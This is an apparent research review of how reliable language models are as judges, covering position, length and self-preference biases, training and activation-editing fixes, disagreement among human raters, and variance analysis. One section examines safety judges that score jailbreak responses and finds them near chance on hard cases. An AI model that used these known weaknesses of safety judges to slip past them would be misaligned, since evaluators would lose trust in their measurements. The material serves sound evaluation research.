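If a bias lies in the weights, more training should be able to remove it. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8B Qwen model in three stages. They first trained it on examples that contained a rubric, reasoning and a verdict. They then trained it to prefer sound verdicts over ones biased by order, length or format, and finally to give matching results in pointwise and pairwise judging.

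Training raised agreement with human labels on PandaLM from 69.6% to 76.8% and the RewardBench score from 82.1% to 84.8%. Although the training records came from a collection of text comparisons, average accuracy also rose on ten sets of questions that combine images and text, from 67.2% to 69.5%, with gains on six sets and losses on three. Pointwise and pairwise verdicts matched in 65.5% of cases, up from 60.6%, so about a third still conflicted even though the training targeted such conflicts.

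These results provide little evidence about the causes of bias, because Yang, Feng and colleagues don't report separate scores for position or length bias. Leaving out the stage aimed at reducing bias lowered agreement on PandaLM by only 1.1 points. The preferred verdicts in that stage came from a stronger judge, so the model may have improved by learning from that judge's knowledge as well as through any reduction in bias.

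Mukherjee and Sitaram's training experiments separate the causes more clearly. Light fine-tuning on 256 human labels raised accuracy on LLMBar from 43.7% to 88.1% but did not help on JudgeBench. This is the expected pattern if a few labels can correct a preference for style but cannot teach a model to solve hard problems. Part of the LLMBar gain may come from a new bias toward shorter answers, though, since always picking the shorter answer is right on about 80% of those pairs.

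Retraining all the weights of a 24B Mistral model on 3,349 labels had a worse result, lowering accuracy on a mixed test from 70.0% to 65.9%. The training was meant to improve judging in general, but accuracy fell from 71.6% to 56.9% on the safety questions and rose only from 69.0% to 71.5% on the rest. The main change was that the model always replied in the required format, up from 0.3% of the time before training. Mukherjee and Sitaram used standard training settings without adjusting them, so better settings might have avoided the loss.

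Developers can also train a judge to reason by rewarding good verdicts. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a version that rewards the judge for being correct and for giving the same verdict when the order of the answers is swapped. This directly targets position bias, but a judge could earn the consistency reward by always choosing the longer answer in close calls. That would replace position bias with length bias, so a test of order alone could not show that the training had made the judge fairer.

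Reasoning offers no clear protection against self-preference either. Yang, Hu and colleagues measured a score of 0.124 for the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B and 0.090 for the ordinary version. They also report scores from 0.336 to 0.540 for the reasoning version on the three main types of question. Those types make up 86% of the questions, so these scores are hard to reconcile with the overall score of 0.124.

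### Editing the activations

Editing activations tests a cause more directly than retraining, because researchers can change one suspected component and leave the rest of the model alone. Mukherjee and Sitaram did this in 41 judges. Replacing a judge's activations with those from a different comparison could change the verdict starting a little over halfway through the layers. A method for reading the verdict directly from the activations only started working about nine tenths of the way through.

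Switching off the attention heads most responsible for position bias reduced it by 33% to 54%, while switching off random heads reduced it by about 3%. Switching off heads chosen on one benchmark also reduced the bias on others by 51%. This is the strongest causal evidence for any of the five explanations, but it leaves about half of the bias unexplained.

Deleting the direction in the judge model's activations that tracked length changed the length bias from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight preference for shorter answers, but agreement with human labels did not change. If length bias had been overriding a correct judgement inside the model, removing it should have increased agreement. The result therefore supports the claim that a learned preference for length affects verdicts, and counts against a simple version of the claim that judge models internally form more accurate judgements than they output.

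*One Bias After Another* (2026) tried similar edits on reward models, which score answers during preference training. Every model tested had a position bias. An older one built on DeBERTa strongly favoured the last option, and all the others favoured the first over the last. Deleting the directions that carried information about position reduced the bias in many cases but did not eliminate it, and the size of the effect varied between models.

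### When a prompt offsets a cause in the weights

Mukherjee and Sitaram also compared their probe with two simpler remedies, using six judges on four benchmarks. The judges' plain verdicts were right 56.8% of the time on average. Accuracy rose to 58.1% with a majority vote over five verdicts, 61.7% with a prompt telling the judge to ignore length and position, and 68.2% with the probe. The prompt achieved about two fifths of the probe's gain without access to the activations. It partly offset biases that the editing experiments had located inside the models, so prompts can reduce at least some biases located there.

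The probe did no better than the prompt on JudgeBench and Arena, but it stayed 17 points ahead on LLMBar and RewardBench 2, where length is most misleading. That gap is the best evidence from these experiments for premise three, but it overstates how much the prompt left unfixed, because the probe had learned from the benchmarks' own labels which kinds of answers are marked as better.

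## Causes in the task

Even a flawless model would look unreliable on some tests. If people disagree about which of two answers is better, no verdict can match them all, and if the reference label is wrong, a correct verdict counts as an error. A judge can also do well on the texts researchers used to validate it and badly on the ones it later grades. These problems come from the question, the labels or the choice of test items, so studying the model's weights would not reveal them.

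### Questions with more than one reasonable answer

Suppose 60% of competent people prefer response A to response B, and a test compares the judge with one of those people, chosen at random. A judge that always picks A matches that person 60% of the time. Two people chosen at random match if both prefer A or both prefer B, which has a probability of

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

If 60% of people prefer one response in a pair, a judge that picks it appears to be wrong 40% of the time, but no judge could do better on that pair. Suppose a test consists of such pairs, with the majority favouring the first response in half of them and the second in the other half. A judge that always sided with the majority would have a kappa of only 0.20 with an individual person, and two people would have a kappa of 0.04 with each other.

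The result also depends on how many people vote on each label. A majority vote magnifies a small lead, as it does with repeated runs of a judge, so with 101 voters the judge that always picks A would match the label 98% of the time. The label would still not show that 40% of people disagree.

A judge that picked A in 60% of its runs would reproduce the division of opinion exactly. Standard tests would still rate it below the judge that always picks A, because it would have a flip rate of 40% and agree with a random person only 52% of the time. Divided opinion could also help explain the narrow range of kappas on MT-Bench and the 60.6% agreement between unanimous judges and Arena voters, though neither result proves it.

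Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, use the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where the criteria allow several valid interpretations, so that a rater could consider more than one rating reasonable. This can happen for a single rater as well as between raters. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* separates two sources of the problem. An instruction is ambiguous if it gives too little context to show what the speaker meant, and vague if it relies on a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype".

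### How one label per item can favour the wrong judge

Most validation studies ask each rater for a single label, even when the rater thinks two labels are reasonable. In the March 2025 version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan and colleagues describe what this loses. They call all the labels that a rater considers reasonable the rater's response set. Leaving aside careless mistakes, the share of people who choose label k is

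Σ (share of people with response set S) × (chance that they pick k from S), summed over every set S

Different opinions can therefore produce the same votes. Suppose 30% of raters call a comment toxic and 70% call it not toxic. Each rater may consider only one label reasonable, or 60% may consider both reasonable and pick one at random while the other 40% accept only "not toxic". A website that hides comments when at least half of raters consider "toxic" a reasonable label should hide this one only in the second case. Guerdan and colleagues prove that single labels cannot distinguish such cases unless the task is fully specified. Adding a third option, "either", would be one way to specify it here.

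The lost information can lead a team to choose the wrong judge. Suppose people consider 20 of 100 comments clearly toxic, 40 clearly not toxic, and 40 open to either label. When they have to choose, they label all 40 open comments "not toxic". The first judge sorts the comments into the same three groups but labels the open ones "toxic" when it has to choose, so it agrees with people's labels on 60 comments. The second misses half of the clearly toxic comments and labels everything else "not toxic", so it agrees on 90.

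For a team that wants to hide every comment people could reasonably call toxic, the first judge is right on all 100 comments and the second on only 50. The second judge is better for a team that wants to hide only the clearly toxic ones. The agreement figures are the same for both teams, so neither team can use them to choose a judge.

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 real rating tasks. Judges chosen by their agreement with single labels performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen using response sets, though the gap was usually smaller.

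The March version also includes a case study of online comments, in which raters could answer "very toxic", "toxic", or "not toxic or hard to say". Nobody knows how many of the raters who gave the last answer would also have accepted "toxic". Assuming none would have, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with the raters on whether to hide a comment 61% of the time, and Mistral Small agreed 6% of the time. Assuming 40% would have, Claude agreed 42% of the time and Mistral Small 100%.

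Such extreme figures would make sense if Mistral Small called nearly every comment toxic. If 40% of the raters who didn't call a comment toxic would also have accepted that label, the comment counts as toxic even when only a fifth of raters chose it, because 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 is 0.52, just over half. Response sets do not guarantee a good choice either, since one measure based on them still favoured Mistral Small under the assumption that nobody else would have accepted "toxic".

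Collecting more ratings per item also helps. In simulations for the March version, Guerdan and colleagues found that going from one rating to three improved the choice of judge more than any other change they tried. One rating per item on a fully specified task worked about as well as three on an underspecified one. Random mistakes by raters mattered less, because they affect every candidate judge's score similarly. However, the simulations gave every possible response set the same average share of raters, so they represent tasks on which raters are very divided.

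### Why close pairs produce so many changed verdicts

Brocai and Becker argue that researchers give too much weight to inconsistent verdicts on close pairs. They start from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every text a strength θ. The probability that text i beats text j is

1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_i − θ_j)))

If the strengths differ by 0.2, the stronger text should win 55% of comparisons, so a changed verdict is weak evidence of a faulty judge. If they differ by 3, the stronger text should win 95% of the time, so a verdict for the weaker text is strong evidence of an error.

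Brocai and Becker simulated judges that all agreed with the human on exactly 60% of pairs and differed only in which pairs they got wrong. Judges that erred mostly on close pairs recovered the true ranking well, but those that erred mostly on pairs that were far apart did much worse. Measuring agreement with people on individual pairs would not have revealed this difference.

They then ran six small models on 200 school texts and 200 student essays. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders of the two texts on 78% and 80% of pairs. But their rankings' correlation with the teachers' ranking, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.69 for nano and 0.83 for mini. Gemma 3 4B gave the same verdict in both orders on only 22% of pairs, and otherwise chose whichever text came first. Its ranking still had a correlation of 0.68, because a preference for the first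 text cancels out when the judge sees both orders, and its few stable verdicts were enough to separate the clearest texts from the least clear.

Across the judges and both sets of texts, ranking accuracy had a correlation of 0.90 with consistency on far-apart pairs, 0.56 with overall consistency, and 0.25 with consistency on close pairs. Brocai and Becker say the correlation with overall consistency is too weak to use for choosing a judge, since it was not statistically significant. But they had only 12 data points, two from each judge, so the test could easily miss a moderate relationship.

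### Ties and verdicts that form a circle

Verdicts are intransitive if they fit no single ranking, as when a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Intransitivity can distort a leaderboard that compares every model with one fixed opponent. If B is the opponent, A wins and C loses, so A ranks above C even though the judge prefers C in a direct comparison. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) therefore proposes a tournament in which every model meets every other, and a version that needs less computation because it mostly pairs models of similar strength.

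Many apparent violations of transitivity come from ties. Suppose a judge can only detect quality differences of at least one point, and three texts have true qualities of 5.0, 5.7 and 6.4. The judge rates the first and second as tied, and the second and third as tied, but prefers the third to the first. Transitivity would require the first and third to tie as well, yet all three verdicts are reasonable for a judge with limited precision.

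Brocai and Becker counted a verdict that changed with the order of the texts as a tie, and found that the pattern of two ties and a win accounted for most violations. It appeared in 3.6% to 29.3% of all groups of three, depending on the judge and the texts. Full circles made up 0.0% of groups for every judge. The rate of violations correlated strongly with the rate of changed verdicts (0.93), so the two measures mostly count the same indecision.

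Their review of earlier work suggests the same thing. By their account, *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) traced 85% to 90% of violations to ties, and *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* found them mostly in pairs of answers close in quality. They also cite Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), who found that even top models fail tests of order and transitivity on about a quarter of difficult cases. That rate is hard to interpret without knowing how much the answers differed in quality.

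### When a changed verdict is a defect

A changed verdict is a reasonable way to indicate a near-tie only if the two answers are close in quality. On JudgeBench, where one answer is always wrong, a changed verdict suggests that the judge lacks the knowledge to grade the question. Even the five steadier judges in Brocai and Becker's tests changed between 3% and 10% of their verdicts on school texts that teachers had ranked far apart. Brocai and Becker see these changes as real differences between the models' idea of clarity and the teachers'. They add that the teachers' ratings may not match what students understand, so the ratings could be partly at fault.

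When people also find two answers close in quality, a consistent bias in the judge's verdicts can distort the comparison between models. Showing the judge each pair in both orders removes an advantage for the first answer, but a preference for longer answers could still put one of two equally good models well ahead.

How the verdict is used also matters. Random changes in the verdicts on close pairs do little harm to a ranking based on thousands of comparisons, but they matter when a single verdict decides whether a person reviews a transcript for signs of dangerous behaviour. In a leaderboard of the best current models, many pairs are likely to be close, so errors on them could decide the order at the top. Brocai and Becker expect close pairs to matter more as judges improve.

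### Safety judges on responses unlike their test data

Some judges do well in validation and then fail because the texts they grade have changed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines this in judges that decide whether a model has complied with a harmful request. Researchers use these judges to measure how often attacks get past a model's safety training. The audit used 100 requests from HarmBench, four open models and five published attack methods. Hired labellers rated the responses from 1, for a clear refusal, to 5, for full compliance, and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. In a check of 90 assignments, the study's researchers agreed with the labellers 95% of the time on whether a response was harmful.

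The audit reports 6,442 labelled responses in one passage and 6,642 elsewhere. The second figure is the sum of its two batches.

Four specialised safety judges did only slightly better than a coin flip on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. The audit gives their average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Accuracy also varied with the model under attack. With unmodified requests, the accuracy of HarmBench's own classifier ranged from 45% on responses from Llama 3.1 8B to 58% on those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

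Changing the threshold for calling a response harmful would not have helped much. Given one harmful and one harmless response from Llama 3.1 8B, the judge JailJudge scored the harmful one higher 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Combining judges did not solve the problem either, because on some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong answer. Three of the four judges had overall accuracies of 51% to 59%, but were right on only 17% to 30% of the responses that all the other judges got wrong.

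These results seem to conflict with the low errors on HarmBench that Dev and colleagues measured for general-purpose models such as GPT-4.1. Much of the difference could come from how the audit selected its responses. Another judge, StrongREJECT, screened all the outputs, and people labelled only those it had flagged as harmful. This kept them from labelling mostly plain refusals, but it also removed the easiest cases. Suppose a judge recognises all 900 plain refusals in a set of 1,000 responses and gets 55 of the other 100 right. Its accuracy is 95.5% on the full set and 55% on the difficult responses.

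The screening also puts judges that resemble StrongREJECT at a disadvantage, because the sample contains many of that judge's false alarms. People considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses harmful, or 22%. (The audit gives these counts but swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses.) In addition, all four judges were specialised safety models, not general models, and HarmBench's classifier was built on Llama 2, released in 2023. The audit is therefore good evidence that validation on ordinary responses can hide serious failures, but weak evidence about how often the strongest general models of 2026 would fail on the same responses.

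Some disagreement may also come from labellers and judges using different criteria. The human labellers looked at whether the model tried to comply, and counted instructions as harmful even if they would not work. HarmBench's rubric disqualifies some incomplete responses, so a judge that follows it could mark a response harmless for reasons the labellers ignored. This could explain some missed harmful responses, but not the many false alarms.

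Those false alarms inflate the reported success of attacks. The audit corrects for them with

corrected success rate = reported success rate × share of flagged responses that are truly harmful

If a judge flagged 80% of attacks as successful and only 22% of those flags were correct, the corrected success rate would be about 18%. This correction considerably lowered the success rates of several attack methods. In one comparison, the method with the highest reported rate had the lowest corrected rate.

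False alarms do the most damage when an evaluation examines many responses to the same request and counts a success if the judge flags any of them. A judge with a 1% false-alarm rate that reads 100 harmless responses has a 63% chance of flagging at least one. The audit recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request. If each flag has a 22% chance of being right, independently of the others, five flags have a 71% chance of including at least one harmful response. The actual chance is probably lower because responses to the same request often resemble each other.

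The corrected rates may be too low, because the formula removes false alarms without adding any harmful responses that the judge missed. Nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT had passed, so the audit cannot be used to estimate how many of them were harmful.

The researchers also offer a smaller benchmark of the 41 requests on which the judges did best. Average accuracy on these requests rises to 70%, though part of the gain may come from using the same labels to choose the requests and to measure the improvement. An evaluator who used only this set would also learn less about the kinds of harm that judges are worst at recognising.

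### Marking against a known answer

LLM judges agree closely with people when the prompt includes the correct answer. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave the judge a question, the correct answer and a model's response, and asked only whether the response matched that answer. The main judge was Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheap model even then. Three undergraduates did the same task for 600 responses from each of six question sets. The table gives the agreement among the three students, measured by a version of kappa for more than two raters, and the kappa between the judge and the students' majority verdict.

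| Question set | Among the students | Judge and students |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science) | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| OpenbookQA (multiple-choice science) | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level multiple choice) | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 0.69 | 0.67 |

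The judge did not have to solve the problem or decide what makes an answer good. Agreement was lowest on NarrativeQA, where a correct answer can take many forms and it is often debatable whether a short phrase means the same as the reference. The students also disagreed more on NarrativeQA, so the lower agreement probably comes more from the questions than from the judge.

The questions in GPQA Diamond are at graduate level, yet undergraduates and a cheap model could mark responses consistently because they only had to compare them with the right answer. Much expert work, such as advice on an unusual medical case, has no such answer. The judge then needs the expertise itself, and a team needs experts to check its verdicts. High agreement on GPQA when the judge is given the answers is therefore no evidence that the same judge could assess an expert's open-ended advice.

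Hua and colleagues mainly tested whether models are as sensitive to the wording of questions as earlier studies had claimed. They gave Gemma 2 the same ARC-Challenge questions in 12 different prompt templates. When they scored the model by the probabilities it gave to the answer options, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When Gemini judged its written answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Most of the apparent instability came from the scoring method. Using GPT-4o-mini as the judge gave nearly the same results.

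On MATH, a program that simplified mathematical expressions before comparing them gave results as stable as an LLM judge's. The experiment varied only the prompts for the models under test, so it doesn't show that a judge would be equally stable if someone reworded the judge's instructions.

### Where a clearer prompt can help

A clearer prompt can correct errors caused by an unstated criterion. For example, if labellers count harmful instructions that would not work and the judge does not, one sentence in the prompt could resolve the disagreement. It can do the same for a vague concept if the team can agree on a definition and its labellers used that definition.

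If people still disagree after reading the same definition, a more detailed prompt can only make the judge favor one side. Telling it to value brevity over detail would move its verdicts toward those of people who want short answers and away from everyone else's. On a pair of responses that divides people 60 to 40, no wording could raise the judge's agreement with a random person above 60%. A team can report how divided people are or decide whose preference should count, but in either case the disagreement among people is not an error by the judge.

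A prompt can supply missing knowledge only if someone already has it, as the benchmarks' creators did in the tests by Hua and colleagues. Otherwise, it can at most give the model room to work out the answer.

Fixing an unrepresentative validation set takes different data, not a different prompt. A team could reword its prompt until the judge was right on 95% of a set of mostly plain refusals and still not know how it would handle an evasive or garbled response. To find out, the team would have to label a sample of the responses the judge will grade, including some that the judge passes as harmless, and label new ones when the models or attacks change.

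## Experiments that would identify the causes

When a judge disagrees with people, the cause could be its weights, an unclear prompt, or a question that people also disagree about among themselves. Researchers can't distinguish these causes from a single agreement figure, so they have to vary one and hold the others fixed.

### What agreement with people leaves untested

Researchers usually validate an LLM judge by showing that its scores correlate with human ratings. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni and colleagues call this convergent validity and argue that it can be no better than the ratings. In SummEval, their main example, raters scored five summaries side by side from 1 to 5, and rated fluency by whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical. Later studies gave LLM judges different instructions but compared their scores with those same ratings. One used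 its own definition of fluency and a 1-to-3 scale, and another gave no definition. If the scores still correlate, the judge and the raters may share only a general impression of which summaries are good.

Chehbouni and colleagues question the assumptions that language models can stand in for human raters, are capable evaluators, scale, and are cheap once all costs are counted. When they wrote in 2025, researchers had done little to test some of what these assumptions require. The studies they reviewed on judges' explanations checked whether the explanations were coherent or stable, but not whether they reflected how the judge reached its score. Researchers also validate most judges on public benchmarks, which the models may have seen in training, and nobody had thoroughly measured how much this exposure inflates the results.

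A judge's scores could correlate well with human ratings and still lack discriminant and predictive validity, so each needs its own test. A test of discriminant validity changes only the relevance of a summary and checks that the judge's fluency score stays the same. A test of predictive validity checks whether the scores predict an outcome outside the test, such as whether readers of a summary answer questions about the article correctly.

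### Splitting the variance of a score

Generalizability theory is a method for finding the sources of differences between scores. Cronbach and colleagues set it out in 1972 for educational and psychological tests, where a mark depends on the question and the examiner as well as the student. For an LLM judge, the sources include the item, the prompt, the order of presentation, the judge model and the run. Researchers collect scores for the same items under many combinations of the other sources, then estimate how much variance each source adds.

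As in the regression by Dubois and colleagues, a judge that is equally harsh to every model leaves the ranking unchanged. For comparisons between models, a judge, prompt or other source therefore adds error only through its interaction with the tested model, which means affecting some models more than others. Leaving out combinations of three or more sources, the error variance of a model's average score is

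V(item)/n_i + V(prompt)/n_p + V(order)/n_o + V(judge)/n_j + V(run)/(total number of calls)

Each of the first four V terms is the variance of the interaction between the tested model and one source of variation. V(run) is the variance between identical calls. Each n is the number of items, prompts, orders or judges in the average.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A team compares chatbots on 100 questions, with each answer scored from 1 to 10. It uses one judge, one prompt and one order of the criteria, and calls the judge once per question.

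| Source of error | Variance | Divided by | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1.00 | 100 | 0.01 |
| Prompt wording | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Order of the criteria | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Choice of judge | 0.09 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Run | 2.00 | 100 | 0.02 |
| Total | | | 0.14 |

The gap between two chatbots' scores has twice this variance, so the team can detect only gaps of at least 1.96 × √(2 × 0.14), or about 1.04 points. Calling the judge ten times per question lowers this threshold to 0.97. Using four wordings of the prompt lowers it to 0.95, mostly because of the extra calls. Using three judges lowers it to 0.72 and costs less than either of those changes. Extra calls help little because averaging over 100 questions already removes most of the single-call variance, which is large at 2.00.

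If the 0.09 had come from the prompt, the team should have rewritten the prompt or averaged over several versions. If most of the total had come from variation between runs, the team should have repeated the calls. However, the split doesn't show which judge is right. Like the regression by Dubois and colleagues, it also can't detect an error that every judge makes.

### What these studies have found about prompts

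Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, applied the method to about 350,000 judgements. In the main design, nine judges scored up to 42 systems three times each, on questions from several benchmarks. With one judge, adding questions can raise reliability only to a ceiling:

ceiling = V(system) / (V(system) + V(system × judge))

The usual standard is 0.8. The ceiling on MT-Bench questions with a generic rubric was 0.60 across all nine judges, including an old model and a deliberately weak one. It was 0.798 across the six current models, and between 0.83 and 0.93 on the other three sets of questions. Current judges therefore disagree less about which systems are better, and one is often enough.

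When Anand replaced the generic rubric with MT-Bench's template, 10-point scale and reference answers, the number of judges needed to reach 0.8 fell from 18 to 3. Pairwise judging in both orders raised the ceiling to 0.986 in a test of 11 systems, though a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when it came first. The MT-Bench result is evidence against the second premise, but Anand made three changes at once, and one of them gave the judge the answers. Testing each change separately would show how much the template alone contributed.

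A result from a safety benchmark appears to show the opposite. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) had three judges rate 141 responses under several wordings of the prompt. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and the wording for less than 0.5%. The interaction between wording and judge accounted for another 12.4%, so changing the wording moved different judges' scores in different directions.

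But Messing's wordings all had to keep the same rubric, answer format and level of reasoning. His result shows that paraphrasing a prompt is unlikely to help, but leaves open whether a better rubric would. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) varied the prompts more, using a basic one, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning and one that imitated looking up documents. Like Messing, it attributes little of the variance to prompts, even counting their interaction with the model, but three kinds of prompt are a small sample.

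Messing's figures also show that the benefit of extra calls shrinks quickly. Compared with one prompt and one judge, three prompts and three judges would cut the standard error by 49% with nine times as many calls. Five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions would need 120 times as many calls as one prompt and one judge, but would cut the standard error by only 5% more.

Stored replies nearly corrupted Anand's data. The service that passed requests to the models saved earlier replies and at first returned exact copies for 99.8% of the repeated calls, so run-to-run variance appeared to be zero. Anyone who repeats calls through such a service has to check that each reply is new.

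### Tests that diagnose a judge

A judge may give unstable scores because small changes to its prompt affect it, or because it can't distinguish good texts from bad ones. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, separate the two with a model from exam research. It gives each text a hidden quality θ and sets the probability of a score of at least k to

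1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β_k)))

Here β_k is the quality at which a text has an even chance of scoring k or more, and α measures how sharply the scores respond to quality. Choi and colleagues made three altered copies of each prompt, with typing errors, extra line breaks or a few synonyms, and estimated α and β separately for each copy.

None of the seven judges, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, met the standards for both stability and reliability on every criterion. Changing the prompt's wording and changing the rating scale fixed different problems. Detailed instructions with step-by-step reasoning made many of the scores on a set of dialogues steadier. For GPT-4o's naturalness scores, the measure of variation between prompt copies fell from 0.28 to 0.01. But reliability, the share of the variance in estimated quality that is not estimation error, rose only from 0.71 to 0.73 on average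 across the seven judges and five criteria. Replacing the 3-point scale with a 5-point one raised it to at least 0.90 for every judge on the three criteria that were retested.

This kind of reliability can't rule out bias either, because the statistical model estimates θ from the judge's own scores. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out length bias, position bias and self-preference. Their comparison with human ratings is more informative about validity. On text, the judges' estimates of quality generally rose with the human scores, as they would if the judges were only harsher or more lenient than people. On some image tasks the estimates didn't rise steadily, so the judges may have graded something different from what people graded.

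Another approach is to edit the responses and see which edits change the verdict. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents software that does this automatically. The software changes a response's spacing, wording or length, or rewrites the response so that the correct verdict reverses. The researchers tried it with judges from four model families on four benchmarks, and no judge did well throughout. On two of the benchmarks, HarmBench and a set of school essays, the judges scored lowest on the tests that changed only the layout.

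The samples were too small to rank the judges. Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of 16 agent transcripts that the software had edited to break the rubric, and the other three judges caught 14. People had to correct 14 of those 16 edited transcripts before the test; otherwise, the judges would have been tested on faulty items. The harness can show that layout affects a judge's verdict, but not whether that effect came from training on human preferences or existed before it.

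Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, estimate which of a panel's verdicts are likely to be wrong, without using human labels. For judge j, item i and test condition c, they model the log-odds that the first answer wins as

a_j × q_i + b_j + δ_c + κ_jc

The term q_i is the panel's shared preference on the item, a_j is how strongly the judge follows it, and b_j is the judge's general lean. The last two terms are the effects of a change, such as swapping the answers, on the whole panel and on that judge in particular. An item gets a high risk score if the panel is undecided, if the judges' confidence poorly matches what the other judges' verdicts predict, or if such changes affect the verdict.

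On Chatbot Arena, a panel of 17 judges was wrong on 34.3% of items overall and on 19.5% of the half with the lowest risk scores. The best of four simpler methods reduced the error rate to 22.2%. On MMLU, the error rate fell from 23.0% to 6.2%, compared with 7.9% for the best simpler methods. The risk score is useful for choosing which verdicts people should check. But if all the judges share a bias that none of the tested changes affects, the score can stay low on the items where that bias decides the verdict.

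### Errors from the service that runs the judge

Some variation has causes other than the prompt and the weights. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, wanted to test whether a judge could predict from part of a mathematical solution whether the final answer would be right. They first had to show that the judge gave repeatable readings, and they set the required standard in advance. The judge failed to meet it twice, so they never got to their original question.

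In one test, repeated rankings of four solutions had a median correlation of 0.40, below the standard of 0.90, even though the judge's probabilities had typically moved by less than 0.01. The rankings were unstable mainly because all four solutions were right or all four were wrong in about 84% of the tasks. Their probabilities were therefore almost equal, and a tiny change could reorder them.

In the other test, Zhu and Zhang sent the same 100 requests to the same model again a day later, each asking it to rank ten solutions. 78 of the rankings were identical, short of the standard of 99. The top choice stayed the same in 95 of the 100, and 98.6% of all pairs kept their order. Someone who chose the measure after seeing the results could have reported either a failure or near-perfect stability.

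To find the cause, they compared replies to identical requests. These matched 80.5% of the time on the same day and 80.0% on different days, so the overnight wait had made no difference. Typical same-day match rates for services from four providers ranged from 74% to 88%. They also cite a test of an open model on a private server, with software meant to keep its output independent of how many requests the server handles at once. Among well-formed replies, the rankings matched 98.7% of the time when the server was quiet and 89.3% when it was busy.

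The private server test changed only the load, so it shows that load can produce instability of this size, but not that load is the cause on commercial services, where outsiders can't observe the load. Most judging tasks are also easier to repeat with the same result than an exact ranking of ten similar solutions. But an experimenter who ran one prompt on a busy afternoon and another at night could mistake a difference in load for an effect of the prompt. Running the calls for both prompts in a random order would avoid this.

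### Experiments that need only the judge's replies

The most direct test of premise two would be to have several judges apply several rubrics to the same items. Each rubric would need a few paraphrases, to separate the effect of its content from the effect of its wording. Four rubrics with three paraphrases each, eight judges, 300 items, two orders and three runs would take 172,800 calls, about half the number of judgements in Anand's study. The outcome measure would be the error rate on labelled items that nobody had used to write or choose the rubrics.

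If one rubric brought most judges close to the best score the labels allow, premise two would fail for that kind of task. If each judge did best with a different rubric, prompts would work, but every new model would need its own rubric. This is a real possibility, because Lail and Markham's maths sentence helped GPT-5.4 but harmed Claude Sonnet 4.6. Premise two would gain support if the judges made the same mistakes on the same items under every rubric.

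To separate a judge's errors from human disagreement, researchers need many people to rate each item. With 50 raters, they can estimate a 60–40 split to within about 14 percentage points, and with 100, to within 10. The raters should also mark every verdict they consider reasonable, as Guerdan and colleagues recommend. Collecting 50 ratings for each of 300 items would cost $15,000 at the dollar per question that Zheng and colleagues quoted.

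Researchers would then compare the judge's error rate on items that people disagree on with its rate on items where nearly everyone agrees. If disagreement among people explains most of the apparent error, the judge should make very few mistakes where they agree. Kohli's results already suggest that disagreement is only part of the explanation, because his judges still shared many errors on sentences where at least 80 of 100 people agreed.

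A third experiment would test whether prompt tuning improves judgement in general or only reduces the biases it targets. Researchers could choose ten biases, tune a prompt to reduce five of them, and measure all ten before and after. They would then repeat the test, tuning a prompt to reduce the other five. The test also needs edits to the answers that ought to change the verdict, since a prompt that made the judge ignore every edit would appear to remove every bias.

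If the biases left out of the tuning fell about as much as the others, this would count against the view that prompts only fix known faults. If they stayed the same or grew, this would support that view. Soumik's reasoning prompt points to the second result, because it weakened Claude's preference for markdown but shifted its preferences towards longer answers.

The remaining experiment would test whether waiting for better models is enough. A team would run every major release on the same private set of items, once with a fixed prompt and once with a prompt tuned for the new model. An unchanged open model on the team's own server would act as a control, because any drift in its results would have to come from the testing setup.

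Position bias can fade on easy items, so the set would also need new pairs for each release, chosen so that the new judge is right on about 70% of them. If a bias disappeared on these pairs too, with the prompt unchanged, waiting for new releases would be a better plan than research. If the bias lasted through several releases, or reversed as the reaction to padding did, that would be evidence against waiting.

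### Experiments that need weights or training checkpoints

To find out when a judge acquires a bias, researchers would test one model after each stage of its training: pretraining, instruction tuning, preference training and reasoning training. Each version would judge the same pairs of responses, with the same edits to length, tone and order. Because early versions follow instructions poorly, every version should get worked examples and answer in the same simple format.

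If preference training causes the bias towards polished style, the bias should increase sharply during that training. If the bias is already at full strength beforehand, that would count against the explanation. A stronger test would train two copies of one checkpoint, one on ordinary preference data and the other on preference data in which the more polished answer wins exactly half the time. Any lasting difference between the copies would come from the data. Both tests need saved checkpoints, so only the developer can run them on a closed model.

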